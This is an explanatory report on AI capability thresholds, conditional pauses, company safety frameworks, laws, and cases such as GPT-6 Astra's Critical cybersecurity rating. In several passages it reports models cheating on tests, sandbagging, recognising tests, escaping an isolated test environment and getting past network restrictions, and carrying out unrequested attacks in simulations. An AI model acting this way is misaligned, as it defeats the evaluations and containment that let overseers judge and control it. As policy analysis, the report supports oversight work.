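Nobody has agreed to any limits yet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on 22 November, a week before the company did, and based them partly on perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text). Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he named neither a first limit nor a date for it. OpenAI's later proposal also leaves open how to enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

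### Milestones that people later dismiss

When a model does something people thought was decades away, some of them decide the task was never a good sign of intelligence. One participant in the 2023 debate wrote that if he had heard that year's models described in 2018, he would have said AI was about to transform the world. Once the models arrived, it was easy to conclude instead that their abilities mattered less than people had thought. A written threshold at least records what people expected before they had a reason to change their minds.

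But the people who dismiss a milestone are sometimes right. If a developer had promised in 2021 to pause once a model passed the bar exam, it would have had to stop in 2023 for GPT-4, which could not do a lawyer's job. A pause tied to beating experts on the virology test would probably also have come too early. Alaga and Schuett compare repeated warnings of this kind to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. After a few halts for harmless models, fewer people would take the next halt seriously.

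A promise to investigate would avoid most of that damage. A developer that thinks a milestone means less than it once believed would have to publish its evidence, such as results from a trial with novices, before going further. So wanting to keep people honest about past predictions is a good reason to fix a score in advance, but not to attach a pause to it.

### Goodhart's law

Alaga and Schuett quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Companies normally want high benchmark scores because they attract customers, but if a high score triggers a pause, companies have a reason to want a low one.

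In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests. The cars met the legal limit during the test but emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide in normal driving. The limit was sensible and the test measured the right gas, but Volkswagen had designed the cars to pass the test rather than to run cleanly.

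An AI developer could achieve something similar with less effort. It could test an early version of a model, spend little time on elicitation, or train the model to refuse questions like those on the test while leaving its knowledge intact. None of this has to be deliberate, since a team under pressure to release may stop testing once the score is below the threshold. A model could also lower its score if it recognised the test, though most of the evidence so far is of models cheating to raise their scores, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

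Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping the questions and parts of the method secret, and using long tests that involve people at several stages. These measures should make it harder to train for a test, but they also make it harder for the public to check the result. An auditor can confirm the score without revealing the questions, but the public then has to trust the auditor instead of the developer.

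When a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI requires its testers to either find a way around the underperformance or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. If this rule covered suspiciously low scores in general, it would remove much of the benefit of holding a score down, though someone would still have to notice that the score is suspicious.

Public pressure can distort a company's safety work in the same way. Some safety researchers opposed public campaigns for a pause because they feared companies would do the work that looks best to outsiders. In the worst case, compliance and publicity staff would replace the people who do difficult technical research.

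### Why two months and not one?

The LessWrong post concedes that its two-month limit is "somewhat arbitrary" but defends committing to something concrete. Speed limits are also arbitrary, since driving at 51 kilometres an hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 50, but drivers and police need to know when someone has broken the rule.

The faster scores rise, the less the exact limit matters. If time horizons double every 3.5 months, lowering the limit from a two-month horizon to a one-month horizon brings the halt forward by 3.5 months, and raising it to a four-month horizon delays the halt by as much. The required success rate can matter more. In the earlier invented example, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, so applying the same limit to the 80% horizon instead would delay the halt by two doublings, or seven months.

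On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of threshold would hardly have mattered, because any threshold between 30% and 63% would have been triggered by the same release, GPT-6 Astra.

The objection that a threshold is arbitrary is weak when scores are rising fast, provided the benchmark measures the right thing. It is stronger when scores have stalled just below the threshold, because a small change in prompts or scoring could then decide whether a company stops work.

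### Racing up to the line

Developers may assume that everything below a threshold is allowed. Critics say that waiting for the threshold takes the world as close as possible to danger before stopping, when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. The company with the best model when a pause starts may still have the best model when it ends, which gives every company a reason to speed up as models approach the threshold.

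Developers limited to small models during a pause could also find better training methods and apply them all at once when the pause ends. Alaga and Schuett warn that the resulting leap could surprise regulators, and conclude that a pause must slow capabilities research as well as releases.

Companies were racing before anyone proposed thresholds, so thresholds can't be the only cause. A shared pause would also give developers that had neglected safety time to catch up without losing customers. Thresholds add less incentive to hurry when there are several, each with stricter requirements, because a developer that rushes ahead without safeguards will reach its next halt sooner. OpenAI's proposed limits would work somewhat like this, since developers could raise them as safeguards improve.

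### Rivals that keep going

When one company pauses alone, its competitors keep improving their models. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

A rough calculation shows how far such a pause could set a company back. Suppose that time horizons double every 3.5 months and that the paused company makes no progress. A rival's time horizon would grow by about 7% in 11 days, by about 31% in six weeks, and almost elevenfold in a year. A leading company can probably tolerate pausing alone for days or weeks, but it is unlikely to accept a year-long pause unless its rivals stop too.

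The same problem arises between countries. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought fears that China would catch up during an American pause were overblown. They expected pauses to be too short for that, and US limits on chip exports to slow Chinese companies. They also thought those companies had less incentive to build advanced language models because of the risk of upsetting the Communist Party. That last reason now looks weak, because GLM-5.2, which beat human experts on the virology test, comes from a Chinese company, and anyone can download it. A pause that leaves out Chinese developers would now have a bigger downside than in 2023.

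### What a false alarm costs

A pause also delays whatever good the model would have done. In its November proposal, OpenAI listed faster scientific discovery, new treatments and better defences against cyberattacks among the reasons to keep building. Alaga and Schuett estimate that the developer may also lose millions or even billions of dollars. They therefore want a very high threshold for pausing, but also want it to catch every dangerous model, and they don't resolve the conflict between these aims.

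A false alarm need only last until someone shows that the model is harmless, but for some abilities that could take a long time. The laboratory trial with novices took over a year, though the participants worked for only about two months of it. A developer that began planning such a trial only after a pause started might lose a year over a harmless model, but it might lose only a few months if it had prepared the trial when the model passed a lower, early-warning score.

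### The case for pausing now

Some people would stop AI development immediately rather than wait for a test result, partly because they doubt the tests will work. A model might escape during training, before anyone tests it, or hide an ability. In 2023, one supporter of the conditional pause replied that both would probably be too hard even for a person in the model's position. He thought there was a negligible chance that a model could do either before it could pass ten of the twelve ARC Evals tasks.

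Models have since partly escaped their developers' control. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first got out of an isolated test environment. In September, a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access. Neither account describes a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, a step that could make a pause useless.

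The models involved were also far more capable than those of 2023 and might well have set off a trigger from that year, so the incidents don't refute the estimate. They do show that a developer can lose some control of a model before deciding whether to release it.

Supporters of an immediate pause also expect a test-based trigger to go off too late. Governments may need years to negotiate an agreement, and companies must secure their models and redirect thousands of staff. If this takes two years and time horizons double every 3.5 months, horizons would grow more than a hundredfold in the meantime. To stop models at a two-month horizon, the trigger would have to go off at about three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026, even at the low end of METR's range. On these assumptions, a conditional pause with an adequate margin should already have begun.

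Stopping may also get harder with each generation of models. More capable ones are worth more money, so companies will lobby harder to keep them. If one person with a good model can eventually do the work of a research team, secret projects will be harder to detect. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that people may gradually lose influence as society comes to depend on AI, even if no single model does anything dramatic.

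The main reply is that a later pause would be more useful. Safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, and clear test results could persuade politicians who are sceptical today. If AI starts to replace many workers, public anger may make a pause easier to pass into law. One supporter of the LessWrong post would ideally pause now but thinks politicians are more likely to accept a limit set in the future.

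Much of this disagreement is about how long the world would have between the first clear warning and serious danger. If it would have several years, the extra evidence is probably worth waiting for, but if it would have only several months, a treaty that nobody has begun to negotiate would arrive too late. A single company needs a smaller margin because it can stop its own training within days.

### The case against any pause

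Other people think that pauses do more harm than good, partly because of what happens when they end. Chips and training methods keep improving during a pause, so developers can then take several steps at once. If these improvements doubled the effective computing power for a training run every eight months, a two-year pause would end with an eightfold jump. Society would have less time to adjust to each new level of ability than if development had never stopped. Regulators could soften the jump by raising the permitted level gradually, but they would have to resist pressure from companies that had already waited two years.

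Opponents also expect reckless developers to ignore a pause that careful ones obey, so that the most dangerous models would come from the companies least able to handle them. Monitoring gets harder over time because better chips and methods let ever smaller groups train a given model, so an indefinite pause might eventually require worldwide surveillance of computers. Supporters of such a pause answer that governments could restrict chip development and AI research instead. That might be easier than watching every computer, but it would also be a severe restriction.

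Their alternative is to release models step by step, watch for harm, fix what goes wrong and withdraw a model if necessary. This works well for harms that start small, such as bad medical advice or a new kind of fraud. Real use also turns up problems that no test would find. But the approach works badly when the first failure could kill thousands of people. It also fails for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw those.

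Some opponents doubt the danger itself, arguing that AI may be easier to control than people are because developers can train a model's behaviour directly and test it as often as they like. Even if they are right about most models, a conditional pause would do little harm, because it would begin only when a test gave reason to doubt that a model could be controlled.

The objections to long, blanket pauses are much weaker against a halt of a few weeks after a specific result. But a conditional pause has no fixed end. It continues until the developer can show that its model is safe, and the problems with rivals, surveillance and a sudden jump afterwards get worse the longer it lasts.

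## Where do company policies and laws use scores, and who decides that a line has been crossed?

Few safety frameworks specify a test score, and those that do mostly use it to decide what a developer has to test or prepare next. For more serious decisions, such as holding back a model or stopping training, companies have written their thresholds in words rather than as scores. Their own managers then decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

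### Policies with numbers in them

Magic comes closest to using a benchmark score as a trigger. Its policy relies on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming contest problems. If a Magic model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops its models much further or releases them publicly. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic promises to halt development until they are. METR still listed these terms in December 2025.

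Magic treats the score as a sign that a model has become good enough at programming to need proper tests, not as proof of danger. The threshold was just above what a leading model could do in mid-2024, when the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on problems from that April and May. Because LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, a model's score depends on which months' problems the testers use, so a rule based on this benchmark has to specify the months.

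The main weakness is that Magic checks the score only after training. A large training run could take a model from well below 50% to well above it before anyone had to write the tests. Magic would then have to design the tests during a halt, when it would have the most reason to finish quickly.

xAI sets two numerical limits, and both measure how a model behaves instead of what it is able to do. The company accepts the risk of release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry, which it developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The model must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will state something false under pressure when it otherwise gives the right answer. xAI said it planned to add limits based on other benchmarks.

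A highly capable model would pass the first test if it refused dangerous requests, and a weak model would fail if it answered everything. The limit therefore helps to show whether a model's safeguards work, but not whether the model is capable enough to need them. It also doesn't measure the risk from stolen weights, because a thief could train the model to stop refusing.

Neither limit is very strict. If every attempt at a restricted question had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 phrasings would have about a 51% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts are not independent, since a model may always refuse some questions and always answer others. The danger then depends on which questions it answers, which an average doesn't show. A model could also lie in 49% of the MASK cases and still pass.

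### A template for smaller developers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for companies whose models are well behind the best. It lets them skip expensive tests for as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a "General Capability Threshold" on every benchmark in a list of general tests, such as short programming tasks and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.
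- It also scores below a "Pre-Hazard Threshold" on every test in a second list, which covers skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR left the threshold scores blank for each company to fill in, but gave reference results. On questions about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. METR recommends setting thresholds well below the scores of both experts and leading models. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must start more thorough tests and adopt whatever safeguards those tests show to be necessary.

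This rule applies the rule-out test from the start of the report. It will produce many false alarms because a single high score is enough to trigger it. If ten benchmarks each had an independent 5% chance of flagging a harmless model, about 40% of harmless models would trigger the rule. That rate is tolerable if the result is more testing, but not if the result is a pause.

The template suggests using the best models of early 2024 as a reference point for general ability. Probably few developers of large models could still use the exemption, because many freely downloadable models now beat experts on virology questions.

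G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, compares its models with other companies' models instead of using a fixed score. If another company's model is definitively below a dangerous-capability threshold, and a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks, G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold too. This saves work, but if the other model's evaluation was wrong, G42's conclusion may be wrong as well.

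### Thresholds in words

The largest developers describe their thresholds by what a model could help someone do. Three frameworks defined the point at which help with biological weapons requires stronger protection as follows:

| Framework | Who gets help | How much help counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
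| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | None in the definition |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | People or groups with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

All three companies have since revised their frameworks or begun to. Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 in 2025, and in April 2026 version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated 2026). Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and after its model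 Astra had come close to the Critical cybersecurity threshold.

The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows how hard these definitions are to apply. Reasonable people could disagree about whether its best estimate, a 1.42-fold increase in a novice's chance of completing a task, counts as "meaningful" help. The trial's control group used the internet of 2025, whereas OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021. If the newer internet was more useful, the trial understated the uplift as OpenAI defines it. To apply Google DeepMind's definition, someone would also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, which no laboratory trial can measure.

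OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are no easier to apply. A model reaches the High level if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this threshold vague and points out that a model might greatly help human attackers long before it automated their work. The AISI simulation doesn't establish whether a model has reached the High level, because its networks had no defenders.

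OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that it thinks it can measure. It places others in "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical levels. These include a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, or to undermine its safeguards. This avoids thresholds that nobody could apply. But a model may develop a dangerous ability before anyone has a good test for it, and the framework is less useful in that case.

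### From a test result to a decision

Scores have a formal role at OpenAI. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may decide no further action is needed. If they are above, it can conclude that the model has reached the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. The group bases its conclusion on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. It then sends recommendations on safeguards to OpenAI's leadership. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept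 any remaining risk. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

Companies have good reasons to use discretion when they interpret a score. Under a strict rule, a company would have had to accept one of METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. But discretion also lets a company explain away a score it dislikes. The chief executive, who makes the final decision, has strong reasons to release the model because of concerns about revenue and rivals.

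OpenAI has since added more reviews. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves some choice about what the group sees. The 2025 framework, by contrast, sends the group a report on every covered model.

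It is also unclear how many people still work on these assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Google DeepMind assigns the decision to an "appropriate governance function", which must approve the case for a model's safety before release. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists bodies that may be involved, including the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, required them to share summaries of their reports with staff, and let employees report violations anonymously.

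### Clauses that loosen the response

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, under the conditions described earlier. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release has already raised the risk to the world, so its own safeguards can prevent less of the harm. An attacker whom OpenAI refuses to help may be able to get the same help from the rival.

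The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival offers little protection, because the rival may have no safeguards. If the rival were a model whose weights anyone can download, nearly any safeguard would meet the condition. The real limit would be OpenAI's own judgment that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The framework requires a public announcement when OpenAI uses the clause, but not when the group considers rivals' models in its ordinary assessment.

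Other companies have similar provisions. Google DeepMind may treat its protection of model weights as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. The company recommends a high level of security for models that could fully automate AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Meta would stop development only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, that condition would not cover a model that was only as dangerous as a rival's.

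Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, by dropping its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under version 2.2, the company had promised that if it couldn't secure a model that needed stronger protection, it wouldn't train any model of equal or greater ability until it could. In the worst case, it would delete the weights. When version 3.0 came out, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that the company wanted to avoid slowing development.

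The argument for such a condition is that if a company paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. A company may also be more likely to keep a modest promise than one that could put it out of business.

But if every company adopted this condition, only a company far ahead of the others would ever have to pause, and in a close race none would. The leading AI companies have been close in 2026. OpenAI, for instance, took the top score on ARC-AGI-3 from Anthropic in less than six weeks. The condition therefore removes the commitment when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

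*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already warned that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together. Each could justify its standards by pointing to what its rivals were already doing, so this could happen without any company behaving worse than the others.

### How firm are the promises to halt?

That study, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

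Under SaferAI's standard, a company that can't achieve the protection its own thresholds require should commit to pausing development or release until it can. Most companies fell short of this standard because they used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause. SaferAI also found it unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision.

The wording varies a great deal even among the eight companies that METR credits with conditions for halting development:

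| Company | When development stops |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | It finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce |
| G42 | It can't reach the necessary level of security |
| Meta | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and Meta can't reduce the risk |
| OpenAI | A model reaches a Critical threshold before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" |

Microsoft's promise is broad but depends on its own judgment of what is sufficient. NVIDIA's promise commits it to almost nothing. Google DeepMind is also among the eight, but the passage METR quotes only gives examples of when the company would consider further development acceptable. So fewer than eight companies have made a firm promise.

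SaferAI graded documents, so its scores don't show whether a company with a vague policy acts carefully or whether one with a precise policy follows it. The researchers also accept that some low scores may be natural in such a young field. The low scores on oversight are harder to excuse, because other industries have had internal auditors and risk officers for decades. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

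### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. For each systemic risk, the code requires them to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached.

Developers who sign the code may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They must also act if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. The code requires them to elicit a model's abilities with methods at least as good as the state of the art, including steps to reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers. Five of the twelve voluntary frameworks made no commitment to elicit a model's full abilities.

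A "measurable" risk tier doesn't have to be defined by a benchmark score. METR has written sample language for companies that want to follow the code. Under that language, a model is in the unacceptable tier for cyberattacks if it can carry out attacks usually associated with states, without human help and for no more than the cost of hiring experts. A tester can measure the cost, but still has to judge whether an attack is as sophisticated as a state's.

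The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. Benchmark results are among the criteria it may consider, but the Act sets no threshold score.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but they choose the thresholds themselves. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

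The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the California and EU rules. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, although the company had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, so a company that wants to follow the code has to address it.

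California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to avoid setting numerical limits in their frameworks. If xAI released a model that answered 1 in 15 restricted questions, anyone with the test results could show that it had broken its limit. It would be much harder to prove that a company had misjudged whether a model gave "meaningful" help. This incentive is limited, because delaying a major model can cost a company far more than the fine.

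New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. None of these laws sets a test score at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to using scores. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and models likely to perform about as well on commonly used benchmarks, but it didn't name a benchmark or a score. Critics objected that cheaper training would bring more and more small developers under the law. A developer might also not know until after training whether the law covered its model.

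Amendments that summer removed the benchmark test and limited the bill to models that used that much computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. A developer could work out both figures in advance, but the new definition left out models that cost less, however well they performed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

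### Outside checks on the decision

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company had followed its own procedures. The review did not cover "substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that the right people had read a report on a model's abilities, but not that the report was correct.

SB 53 requires companies to report the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. OpenAI promises in its framework to allow outside tests of a model's abilities only if it decides that a release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". A company that wrongly believes its model is harmless might therefore never request the tests that would reveal the mistake.

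In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that places outside assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The arrangement includes a secure workplace, conversations with employees, a process for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors evaluate how well OpenAI's models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. This could reveal safeguards that fail in practice, but it differs from deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

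OpenAI also wants developers to make a written case for safety before they continue advanced training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured documentation for every major run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. An assessor could challenge each step of a written argument, which is difficult when a developer reports only that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a long-term aim and says it is still working on a framework for them.

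METR's template for smaller developers gives outsiders more power than any of these arrangements. Once a model is no longer exempt from full testing, the developer must send its test report to an internal committee and an outside organisation, which together decide which dangerous abilities they can rule out. Before training a larger model, the developer must also show that doing so won't cross a threshold for which it lacks safeguards. The outside organisation must approve that argument, so a chief executive could not simply overrule it.

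## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

Since spring 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had to apply their policies to models that came close to a written threshold. Usually the company added safeguards before it knew whether the model had the dangerous ability. In 2026, companies also started halting training, mostly for reasons that had little to do with test scores.

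### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it could show this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4. It therefore applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed it.

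The evidence included a small uplift trial, described in Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models (the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model). People who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% on average with Opus 4, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. Anthropic considered that result too close to its level of concern to rule the ability out. It also used written tests and had experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and no single score settled the question.

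ASL-3 has two parts. The first limits what users can get from the model. Separate models called classifiers read questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on many questions and so let someone extract a long series of instructions. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up.

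The other part protects the weights from theft, with more than 100 controls designed to stop capable criminals rather than governments. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

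Anthropic said it might remove these protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### OpenAI's High ratings and Google's alert

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and described the safeguards, outside testing and security it was preparing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High and switched on the safeguards.

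OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The system card presents that High rating as a precaution too.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's early-warning result for cyberattacks, described earlier, is the closest example of a score alone leading to a response. But Google only made preparations, and it had deliberately set the warning score below the real threshold, so a false alarm would have done it little harm.

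### Precautionary activation

In these cases, Anthropic and OpenAI activated safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out the capability, a practice called precautionary activation. Developers resort to it because rule-out tests stop helping once nearly every model passes them. Better evidence, such as a trial with novices, takes months to gather, but the release is due in weeks, so the developer has to decide whether to activate safeguards before that evidence is available.

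In the invented example from the start of the report, a test that nearly every model passes leaves the chance of a dangerous ability at 10%. A developer that switches on safeguards at that point accepts that they will probably prove unnecessary. This is reasonable for classifiers and better security. Anthropic also argued that switching protections on early would let it develop and refine them before it depended on them.

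The practice makes it harder to learn how capable the models are. Once a company can't rule out an ability in one model, it is unlikely to rule it out in the next, more capable one. The rating stays the same, so outsiders can't tell a model that might just reach the threshold from one that is far above it. A company that already has the safeguards in place also has little reason to spend a year finding out whether it needed them.

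### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on a few days of tests and the opinions of experts, it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, the company's first at that level.

A model is Critical in this field if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI reported three kinds of evidence:

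- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- On 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- When experts directed it at a well-protected browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

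The perfect score did little to show whether Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of the ExploitBench flaws, so it built the second test. ExploitBench also uses known flaws, but the threshold concerns flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The work with experts is much more relevant to the threshold's definition.

OpenAI still had to judge whether one browser and one operating system counted as "many" systems. It could have argued that they didn't and that Astra was still only High. It chose the stricter reading, although this meant more work before it could release the model.

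In August OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September it judged its safeguards good enough for release, so the Critical rating only delayed the model. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity features.

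Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch attempts that get past the model's training, as about one in twelve did with Astra.

The evidence that Astra itself would behave well is more disputed. OpenAI built tests in which models could avoid a very hard task by attacking the surrounding computers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. AISI then found the opposite ranking in a different simulation, run with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

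One possible explanation is that Astra recognises some tests. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that produces a podcast on AI risk, reports that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time when it was being tested. It also reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether the model was safe. This is a serious objection to OpenAI's claims about Astra's behaviour, but a much weaker one to the Critical rating, because a model that recognises a test can hide an ability but can't fake a working attack on a real browser.

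### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research, which it judges by looking for a lasting doubling in the pace of progress. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic had to look for other evidence and asked its staff.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. None had thought this possible for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. With so few respondents, a couple of different answers would change the results considerably, and Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff.

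Researchers also estimated how much the models raised their own productivity. In February 2026 the median estimate for Opus 4.6 was twofold, and the average for Mythos Preview was about fourfold. By autumn, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated around 12-fold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Todd doubts the absolute numbers, because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Even accurate estimates wouldn't show how much AI speeds up research overall, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

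The pace of progress is a more direct measure. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

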